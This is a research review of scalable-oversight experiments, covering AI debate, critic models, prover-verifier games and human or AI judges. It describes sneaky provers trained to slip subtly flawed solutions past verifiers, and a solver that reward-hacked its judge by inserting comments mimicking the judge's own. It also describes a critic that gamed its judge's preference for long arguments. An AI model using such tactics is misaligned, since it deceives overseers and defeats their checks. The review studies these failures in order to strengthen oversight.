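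The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then froze it. Training it during the debates would have required the right answers, which the people overseeing an AI system won't have. The debaters needed no training. Before each move they explored 10,000 continuations using the judge's scores, so they played close to optimally. The table gives the share of images for which the right digit won.

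| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped much more when the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. Suppose the image shows a 7. If the liar has claimed it is a 1, the honest debater only has to reveal pixels that fit a 7 better than a 1, such as the far end of the top bar. If the liar can wait, it wins whenever the judge picks any digit other than 7, so the honest debater has to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels while the liar steers the judge toward whichever one still looks possible. For the same reason, an AI system is easier to refute when it has to name the 300 mutual friends it claims exist.

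The version with commitment was still hard for the honest player, because the researchers played each image against all nine possible lies and the liar won if any of them worked.

This judge is far less reliable than the one in the theorems. Given six random pixels, it misclassifies the digit about 41% of the time. Debate still produces the right verdict on 88.9% of images, because the honest debater picks informative pixels. On the other 11%, the dishonest debater won even though the honest one was already playing close to optimally, so better debaters would probably not have helped much. These errors come mostly from the judge and from the rules about which pixels the debaters may show.

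The debaters in this game know more than the judge but don't reason better, and a classifier that saw the whole image would not need them. Irving and colleagues substituted this advantage in knowledge for one in reasoning because the AI systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people. The experiment shows that opponents can select good evidence for a weak judge, but it doesn't test whether a judge can follow an argument it couldn't construct. The debaters also present pixels rather than sentences, so they can't persuade the judge with a false statement, as they could a person.

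### Recognizing a flaw and pointing to it

In Saunders and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the critic has no information that the judge lacks. The judge is a program that is always correct about whether an answer is right and whether a critique is valid. Every wrong answer also has a short valid critique, so if a flaw goes unproved, the critic has failed to find one.

For each of five model sizes, the researchers trained a model on 100,000 solved problems and had it answer more problems. They then trained it on 100,000 verdicts on such answers, half of which were wrong, and on 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers.

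They wanted to compare three abilities: generating answers, discriminating between good and flawed answers, and critiquing, which means naming a specific flaw. To put all three on one scale, they looked at the quality of the answers each ability yields:

- For generating, they measured the average quality of the model's answers.
- For discriminating, the model wrote two answers and scored both, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed.
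- For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each, and the researchers preferred an answer whose critique failed the check.

A model that discriminates better than it critiques can detect some flaws that it doesn't point out, either because it can't or because it wasn't trained well enough to. The judge then has nothing to check, and training a system only to avoid valid critiques doesn't discourage those flaws.

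Discriminating and critiquing both did better than generating, except where a model could not do the task at all. Critiquing beat discriminating on addition, on multiple-choice questions about a passage and, in an appendix, on alphabetizing. Discriminating beat critiquing on 3-SAT and on summaries, where people judged the critiques. The gap between discriminating and critiquing did not clearly close as models grew. It stayed about the same on summaries, while critiquing may have improved relative to discriminating on most of the synthetic tasks.

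The comparison favors critiquing, because the critic gets help from a checker with access to the ground truth. Suppose one answer is right and the other is wrong. The checker rejects every critique of the right answer, so a bad critique does no harm. If the critic exposes the wrong answer 60% of the time and the researchers otherwise toss a coin, they keep the right answer 80% of the time.

A critic helps even if it guesses at random. One of the published multiple-choice examples has two questions with four options each. If exactly one of the two chosen answers is wrong, one of the six possible critiques is valid. Picking among the six at random raises the chance of keeping the right answer to 58%, compared with 50% for a discriminator that guesses at random.

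Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explains why critiquing did better on the simple tasks. They also regarded it as a real advantage, since in practice a person would check the critiques. A fairer comparison would have the model predict whether its own critique will pass. They expected critiquing to do worse on that measure but did not test this on these tasks.

On summaries, critiquing did worse than the discriminator even when people saw eight critiques of each answer, but the discriminator may have relied on a writer's style. Critiquing also did worse on 3-SAT, and that result is harder to dismiss because the checker was perfect and the formulas have no authors to recognize.

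None of the synthetic tasks tests whether a critic can help a judge do more than it could alone, because the judge could try every critique itself. Saunders and colleagues suggested a task that would test this, using formulas in which the answer sets one group of variables and the critique sets another.

### Training a verifier against a lying prover

Saunders and colleagues wrote their checkers by hand, but in a prover-verifier game, which is a training method, the judge has to learn what to check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks on yes-or-no questions. The verifier was rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover was rewarded whenever the verifier answered yes, even if the correct answer was no. The prover sent a single message, as in NP.

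The outcome provably depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits before it sees the question and the prover then adapts, the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information to reject false claims.

In one experiment, an image of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels contained a single plus sign, and the question was whether the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover suggested where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The networks learned to use the location of the plus as a certificate without being programmed to do so.

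Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by searching directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. Training with only honest provers thus does little to teach a verifier to check their messages. (The paper's tables call the share of false claims rejected "precision", but the captions' term, "specificity", fits the numbers, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.)

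A 3-by-3 plus fits in only 64 positions, so a verifier that could check them all would not have needed a prover. The attacks also do not establish soundness, which requires that no message exists that would fool the verifier. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that such messages may exist but be hard to find.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set up a similar game with language models and grade-school math problems. A large model played both a "helpful" and a "sneaky" prover. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, learned to recognize correct solutions from training on problems with known answers. The researchers trained the prover and verifier in alternating rounds.

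The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers tested it by training new sneaky provers to attack it. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

In complexity theory, extra computing power never makes a judge worse. In this experiment, a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak for the training to work, but one with as much power as the prover also failed to become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

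Early in training, the sneaky prover's solutions contained several obvious errors. Later ones were mostly sound, with one subtle flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. Such a flaw has a short certificate, but this game has no critic to provide it, so the verifier has to detect the flaw by itself.

Similarly, human contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over the rounds and the sneaky prover's less accurately, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. This suggests a small model can substitute for a hurried person on easy math, but not for a person with more time or strong beliefs about the topic.

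A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems than the helpful prover, but contractors found its solutions much harder to evaluate. Researchers call the accuracy lost in exchange for readable solutions a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem in whatever way works best, and the other rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. The second model has to keep the first one's final answer, even if that answer is wrong.

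Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to train the verifier, but nobody knows the answers to the questions where people most need help. They hoped that a model trained to write checkable solutions to many kinds of solved problems would also write them for unsolved ones, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extended these games to longer conversations and matched each set of rules to a complexity class. In theory, the most powerful rules let the judge question two provers who cannot talk to each other. These rules correspond to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and allows certificates of exponential length.

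The first experiment trained small networks to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes were isomorphic. The verifier was deliberately limited so that it could not do this well alone. It learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly when it could question one prover. The one-message game, debate and the game with two separate provers brought no improvement.

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple strategy: the verifier picks a random node in one graph and queries the prover for a similar node in the other. In the one-message game, the verifier can't send a query, and with two provers the strategy is harder to learn. The game with the most power in theory did worse than a weaker one because training did not produce a good strategy for it.

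The second experiment used language models to check short Python programs against a written description. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, planted a bug in one of two human solutions to each problem, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every protocol improved on a verifier trained alone, and the two based on questioning did best, raising accuracy by around 11%. But an adjustment to the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the protocols' original advantage may have come from a training method that suited the lone verifier badly.

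Soundness concerns the worst case, so Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number, and questioning two provers reduced it the most. However, the test covers only ten runs against provers trained in one particular way, whereas a soundness guarantee must hold against every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the strength of the complexity results does not carry over to machine learning systems, and that their method should not be taken as a guarantee of safety.

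### Rechecking 80 judgements out of 67 million

Guan and colleagues implemented a protocol with a proof of soundness, the one in which the judge rewinds the prover before each question. For the oracle, they trained a classifier with the same design as the judge in the 2018 debates. The prover claims that the classifier would assign a certain digit to more than half of a set of random six-pixel views of an image. The sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million views.

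On the 50 images, the judge rechecked a median of 74 to 80 views, however many there were in total. The number doesn't grow with the total because it depends on the share of the classifier's answers that would have to change to reverse the result, which was typically about 31%. If a random check has a 31% chance of exposing a false claim, 77 checks reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in two trillion.

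With 67 million views, the judge took about an eighth as long as computing the majority directly. Below about seven million views, computing it directly was faster. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as computing it directly.

These times assume that each of the classifier's answers is already stored in a table. If a person judged instead and took a minute per answer, rechecking 80 answers would take an hour and 20 minutes, and judging all 67 million would take more than 127 years. The prover needs all 67 million answers to build its proof, so it would need a way to predict what the person would say.

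The reported runs used only honest provers, so they measure the resources the protocol uses, and the claim that it catches dishonest provers depends on the theorem. The researchers also selected images for which the classifier's majority named the right digit and was fairly robust. On another image, the protocol could correctly confirm that the majority favors the wrong digit, just as a proof about human judgements could confirm a common mistake.

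Guan and colleagues point out that the judge could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many views as it rechecked. The prover becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the computations in this experiment did neither.

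## Experiments with human judges

In Saunders and colleagues' synthetic tasks, a program checked every critique without error. Human judges make mistakes, but the comparison with NP still leads to three predictions about them. They should find it easier to check a critique than to find the flaw themselves, they should reject false critiques, and, if longer debates can settle harder questions, they should judge better once someone has replied to the critique.

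### Finding flaws with a critic's help

Saunders and colleagues tested the first prediction on summaries. They asked labelers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques written by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Six people worked on each question, three with help and three without. In each group of three, one person reviewed a summary written by the model, one reviewed an honest summary written by a person, and one reviewed a deliberately misleading summary written by the same person.

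Labelers with help found about 50% more critiques, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. The number of serious critiques rose along with the minor ones. An earlier test compared different amounts of help:

| Model critiques shown | Minutes per answer | Critiques found per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 |

Labelers who saw eight of the model's critiques found 77% more critiques in the same time, so each took them 4.8 minutes instead of 8.5. That fits the prediction, but labelers would also have been quick if they had adopted the model's critiques without checking them. In the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the writers of the misleading summaries which critiques were valid. The writers accepted 71% of the critiques from labelers with help and 73% from labelers without. With help, the number of valid critiques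 per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4.

Critiques were less useful when people had to choose between two answers. Saunders and colleagues treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made a single judge more accurate by this standard, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

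Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried critics on a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors supplied most of the training material by inserting subtle bugs into the code and describing each one. For comparison, contractors also reviewed code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

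Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made. The models also caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

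These results are good evidence that a critic can find flaws that paid reviewers miss, but weaker evidence that people can check what it finds, because the contractors who compared the critiques had a description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues thought such descriptions were needed because people may struggle to confirm a critique that makes an obscure claim. Contractors also agreed with one another more often when they had a description. The programs were short, and the researchers did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to point to.

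A further test came closer to ordinary checking. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, someone reread the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second reader gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison does not isolate how much the critiques helped the readers, because the critic also chose which answers they reread. No one independently established which of the reported problems were real.

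### Invented bugs and shared critiques

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. To see whether people would catch these false critiques, McAleese and colleagues had contractors start their reviews from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. The contractors commonly deleted some comments. Their finished reviews contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's but more than reviews people wrote alone, so the contractors caught some of the false critiques and missed others. The finished reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than people's unaided reviews.

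A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that can favor longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance between caught and invented bugs would help human raters most. The best balance depends partly on how often raters accept false claims.

A critique can also influence a judge without containing a false statement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a conference submission. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The paper raises the possibility of anchoring, in which the first assessment people see pulls their own toward it. Four ratings are too few to establish this, but if a shared critique does have this effect, the people who read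 it no longer judge independently.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had to decide whether to believe an AI system's answer. The participants faced false answers rather than false critiques, but the difficulty is similar because in both cases someone with little expertise has to reject a plausible claim.

In the main study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their estimate. Finally, they did about 20 minutes of online research and revised it again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of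 them also received guidance from GPT-4, a list of six questions to look into when checking its answer.

The guidance gave no overall advantage. People who received it were right on 73% of the questions, and people who did not were right on 74%. In the first of the study's two waves, with 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. The second wave, with 39 people, showed no significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers without the roughly 16 hours of research each of them did.

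When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after their research. Their confidence rose less than when it was right, so they were not following it blindly. But when they found nothing against the answer, many took that as a sign that it was correct. One participant who ended up more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

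Their searches may have missed the evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues asked experts about the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The experts thought that only 39% of the suggested lines of research, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

A critique would have given participants a specific claim to try to confirm, such as "This exception does not apply, because the speaker is available to testify." A question like "Which exceptions to the hearsay rule apply?" only helps a person decide where to search. The study therefore provides more evidence about deference to an AI system than about checking critiques.

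In a pilot study, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, which they could ask anything. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model gave one argument for each option. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, which is significantly less often. Those who also saw the debates were right 73% of the time, which is not significantly different from the model alone.

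### When a team beats both of its members

An influential earlier study had seemed more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and suggested that part of this success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

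Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, and so scores 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, the team scores 82%, although the person hasn't checked any of the model's answers. On the questions that are too hard for the person, the team does only as well as the model.

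The conversations about factual questions are consistent with this. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people had not talked to the model. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in questions about long stories, where people could not have known the answers beforehand. The pattern does not prove that people copied the model, because difficult questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

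Recchia and colleagues claim their negative results only for the simple methods they tested and for two-option questions. They did not test multi-round debates, and they expect confirmation bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate, for example when the judges are experts.

### One round of argument, then two

Two studies from 2022 tested debates on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 experienced writers read the stories and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. The writers supported each argument with one to three quotations and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds per question, which was not enough time to read the whole story. They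 could open it and click on a quotation to go to its place in the text.

Judges did worst when they had only the story and best when they had the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement. A quotation works somewhat like a certificate, because the judge can confirm with one click that it is genuine and see its context. The judge can't always tell, however, whether it settles the question. The arguments added an interpretation, which the judge had to evaluate in the same 90 seconds. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

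The writers of these arguments had not responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round, in which professional writers wrote a counter-argument to each existing argument, again with quotations. The judges were the better-performing half of 32 people who had taken part in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They judged each question after the first round and again after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they also judged questions with the quotations but without arguments.

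Judges could abstain. The payment scheme initially made this worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure, and this threshold later rose to 75%. The table gives the share of all judgements that were correct.

| What judges saw, besides the story | Abstain below | First judgement | Second judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
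| Quotations | 75% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Quotations and arguments | 75% | 60.6% | 64.7% |

Under the stricter scheme, accuracy rose by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments and by 3.4 points when judges saw no arguments, so the counter-arguments probably did not cause much of the increase. Leaving out abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments or of the second round. With only 16 judges, the study could have missed a small benefit.

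Judges given the arguments did no better than judges given only the quotations, and poor writing does not explain this result. Two annotators scored a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7. They also rated those for the right answers higher than those for the wrong ones.

### One adviser or two debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with advice from a single expert instead of with no arguments. The debaters were people, some recruited from New York University's debate team, who could read a story that the judge could not see. In the single-expert format, called consultancy, the expert argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates and needed less information to reach a verdict.

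The study also compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones. Judges did better in debates when the debaters were more skilled, but worse in consultancies when the consultant was more skilled. Judges find it harder to tell when a skilled consultant is defending a wrong answer, whereas in a debate an equally skilled opponent can expose the error. Supporters of debate hope to see this pattern as AI systems improve. However, the human and AI debaters may have differed in more than skill.

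People's existing beliefs can distort their judgment even when both sides argue well. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on claims about COVID-19, a subject many people already had strong views about. Debates between AI systems raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported early research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

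The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it. In a consultancy, with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% (39 of 80). The improvement in the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final result is not clearly better than guessing. With groups of this size, the nine-point gap between their final results could also be due to chance.

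Carro and colleagues found stronger results when they combined several people's judgements. Votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not help; their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. An individual judge's confidence was also a useful guide to whether they were right. Among the 28% of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, three-quarters were right. In Recchia and colleagues' study, by contrast, people grew more confident in wrong answers, but they had heard from only one side.

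### Judging a critique of a critique

If checking a critique is easier than finding a flaw, then checking a criticism of that critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this idea with 32 university graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, taken mostly from Chinese examinations. In the first stage, participants answered the questions. In the second, they compared two answers from the first stage, explained their assessment and gave their own answer. In the third, they saw two answers and two of these assessments and judged again. They had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

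Wen and colleagues call the second stage a critique and the third a critique of critiques. These critiques are broader than the ones in the NP analogy, which point to a single flaw. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a majority vote among several people's critiques. The researchers count this vote as taking the same total effort as one critique of critiques.

| Questions | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
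|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and people judged critiques faster than they judged answers on four of the five sets. But most of the gain at the third stage could have come from having more people work on the question. A critique of critiques was four points more accurate than a vote in mathematics and less than three points more accurate on the other sets (one question in 64 is worth 1.6 points). A fourth stage raised accuracy again, to 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics, the two subjects where it was tested, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes with the same total effort.

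The researchers then replaced the earlier participants with AI systems. People judged the output of two versions of the model Qwen2.5 on harder questions, which most of these judges could not answer alone. Each column of the table gives the judges' accuracy after they read one more layer of AI criticism.

| Questions and model | No AI help | AI answers | AI critiques | AI critiques of critiques |
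|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The largest gain in every row came from seeing the AI system's answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four rows, and adding critiques of critiques helped in only one. In ten of the twelve combinations with AI help, people were right more often than the AI outputs they were judging, so they did better than they would have by simply deferring to the AI. Wen and colleagues had removed the questions that a model always or never answered correctly, so the figures cover only questions the model sometimes but not always got right.

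These experiments test whether further comments help people who are all looking for the right answer. They do not test soundness, because nobody was trying to mislead the judge. The two critics at each stage could agree, and the judge could reject them both. In the theory's debates, the judge can settle the dispute by checking one final claim, but in these experiments the judge has more to read with every stage.

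### Why the debate studies disagree

Debate tended to help most when it gave judges evidence they could not get by themselves. The judges who heard human debaters in 2023 could not see the story, so they learned about it only from the debate. By contrast, Parrish and colleagues' judges could open the story and had already received the best passages. Carro and colleagues likewise suspect that debate works better when it supplies missing information than when it has to change a belief. Like the 2018 image experiment, debates about a hidden story therefore do not show that judges can follow reasoning they could not have produced.

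Quotations also matter because when the judge can look them up, even a dishonest debater has to work with genuine evidence. Much of the benefit may then come from the evidence, as it did in the one-turn study. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no shared text to quote from, so judges had to weigh one side's assertions against the other's. This may help explain why the judges ended up only slightly above 50%.

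The debaters' skill probably matters too, but it cannot explain the whole difference, because Parrish and colleagues' writers also produced good arguments. None of these studies separately varied access to the text, the debaters' skill and the checking of quotations, so the relative importance of these three factors is unknown.

The studies also measure success differently from a proof system. *FindTheFlaws* notes that oversight research has mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they identify the real error. A judge choosing between two answers can reject the wrong one for a bad reason or by luck. The flaws planted in summaries and the bugs inserted in code allow a stricter test, because whoever planted the error knows what a valid critique has to mention.

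The results also depend on the baseline. A consultant who argues for a random answer is right half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. Real AI systems usually give the answer they rate most likely to be right. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants saw answers of that kind, and a judge who always agreed would have scored 75%. At publication, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had helped human judges beat this harder baseline with a leading AI model as the adviser.

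## Experiments with language models as judges and as critics of critics

Recchia and colleagues' main study took roughly 1,700 hours of people's time to test one kind of guidance from one AI model. AI judges are much cheaper and faster than human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used them in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to compare six arrangements on nine sets of questions, which took about five million calls to language models. Using AI judges also lets researchers control how much weaker the judge is than the debaters. And when debate is used for training, the judge has to score every attempt, which is far more work than anyone could hire people to do.

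But people and models can respond differently to the same debate. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the debates that had made people more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. Debate also brought no comparable gain in most of the other set-ups, some of which gave the models a false belief to start with.

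An AI judge may also share weaknesses with the AI system it judges, because the two have similar designs and training data. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that people overseeing a superhuman system might face quite different failures. But if developers use each generation of AI to judge the next, the AI judge is no longer a stand-in for a person, and these experiments become more realistic.

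### When a critic helps an AI judge

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported tests on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model wrote a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the single-adviser version, the solver also defended its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the solver's model acted as critic and argued for or against the solution, depending on whether it believed the solution was right.

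The last column of the table shows how much better the judge did with a debate than with a single adviser. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every solution.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems solver gets right | Problems judge gets right | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
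| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. In the programming tests, a second adviser did not have the same effect, so the gain there did not come from extra computing power alone.

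The judge's score in these three pairings was within three points of the critic's. A judge that always copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well, so the scores alone do not show that the judges checked anything. The transcripts suggest that they did, because these judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed, compared with 16% to 53% in the two pairings where debate made no difference.

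Checking critiques still did not make the judges much better than the critics. Most of the critics' mistakes were errors they failed to notice, which a judge cannot fix by checking critiques. False objections, which a judge can catch, were less common.

### Training a model to convince a judge

A judge that does well in a single test may do worse once training rewards a model for convincing it. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training.

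Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it added comments to its solutions that were made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

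When the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program rewarded the solver by checking its answers against the correct ones. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

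The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words, but the critic still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions.

This judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right, which is harder than checking a critique. A critic can prove that one step of a solution is faulty, but the answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

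### When the judge lacks the text and when it lacks the skill

The earlier experiments had mostly tested judges that lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without seeing the story. Two AI debaters could see it and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

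| Judge | Alone | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the accuracy gap between having no story and having all of it. People again gained from the debates and did better than the AI judges in every column. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and use the one another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive this way, but less accurate when a single adviser was. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

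Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate also helps a judge that has all the information but less skill. In three of their nine sets of questions, only the debaters could read an article. On those three, judges did better with debate than alone, but no better than a judge given the article. On the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

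Debate beat a single adviser on all nine sets, but the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its side, the judge believed it as often when it chose wrong as when it chose right. In a debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice than with a single adviser, and slightly worse at accepting a right one. The 2026 results on code and puzzles are more encouraging because those judges could see the whole problem and their advisers defended answers they had chosen themselves.

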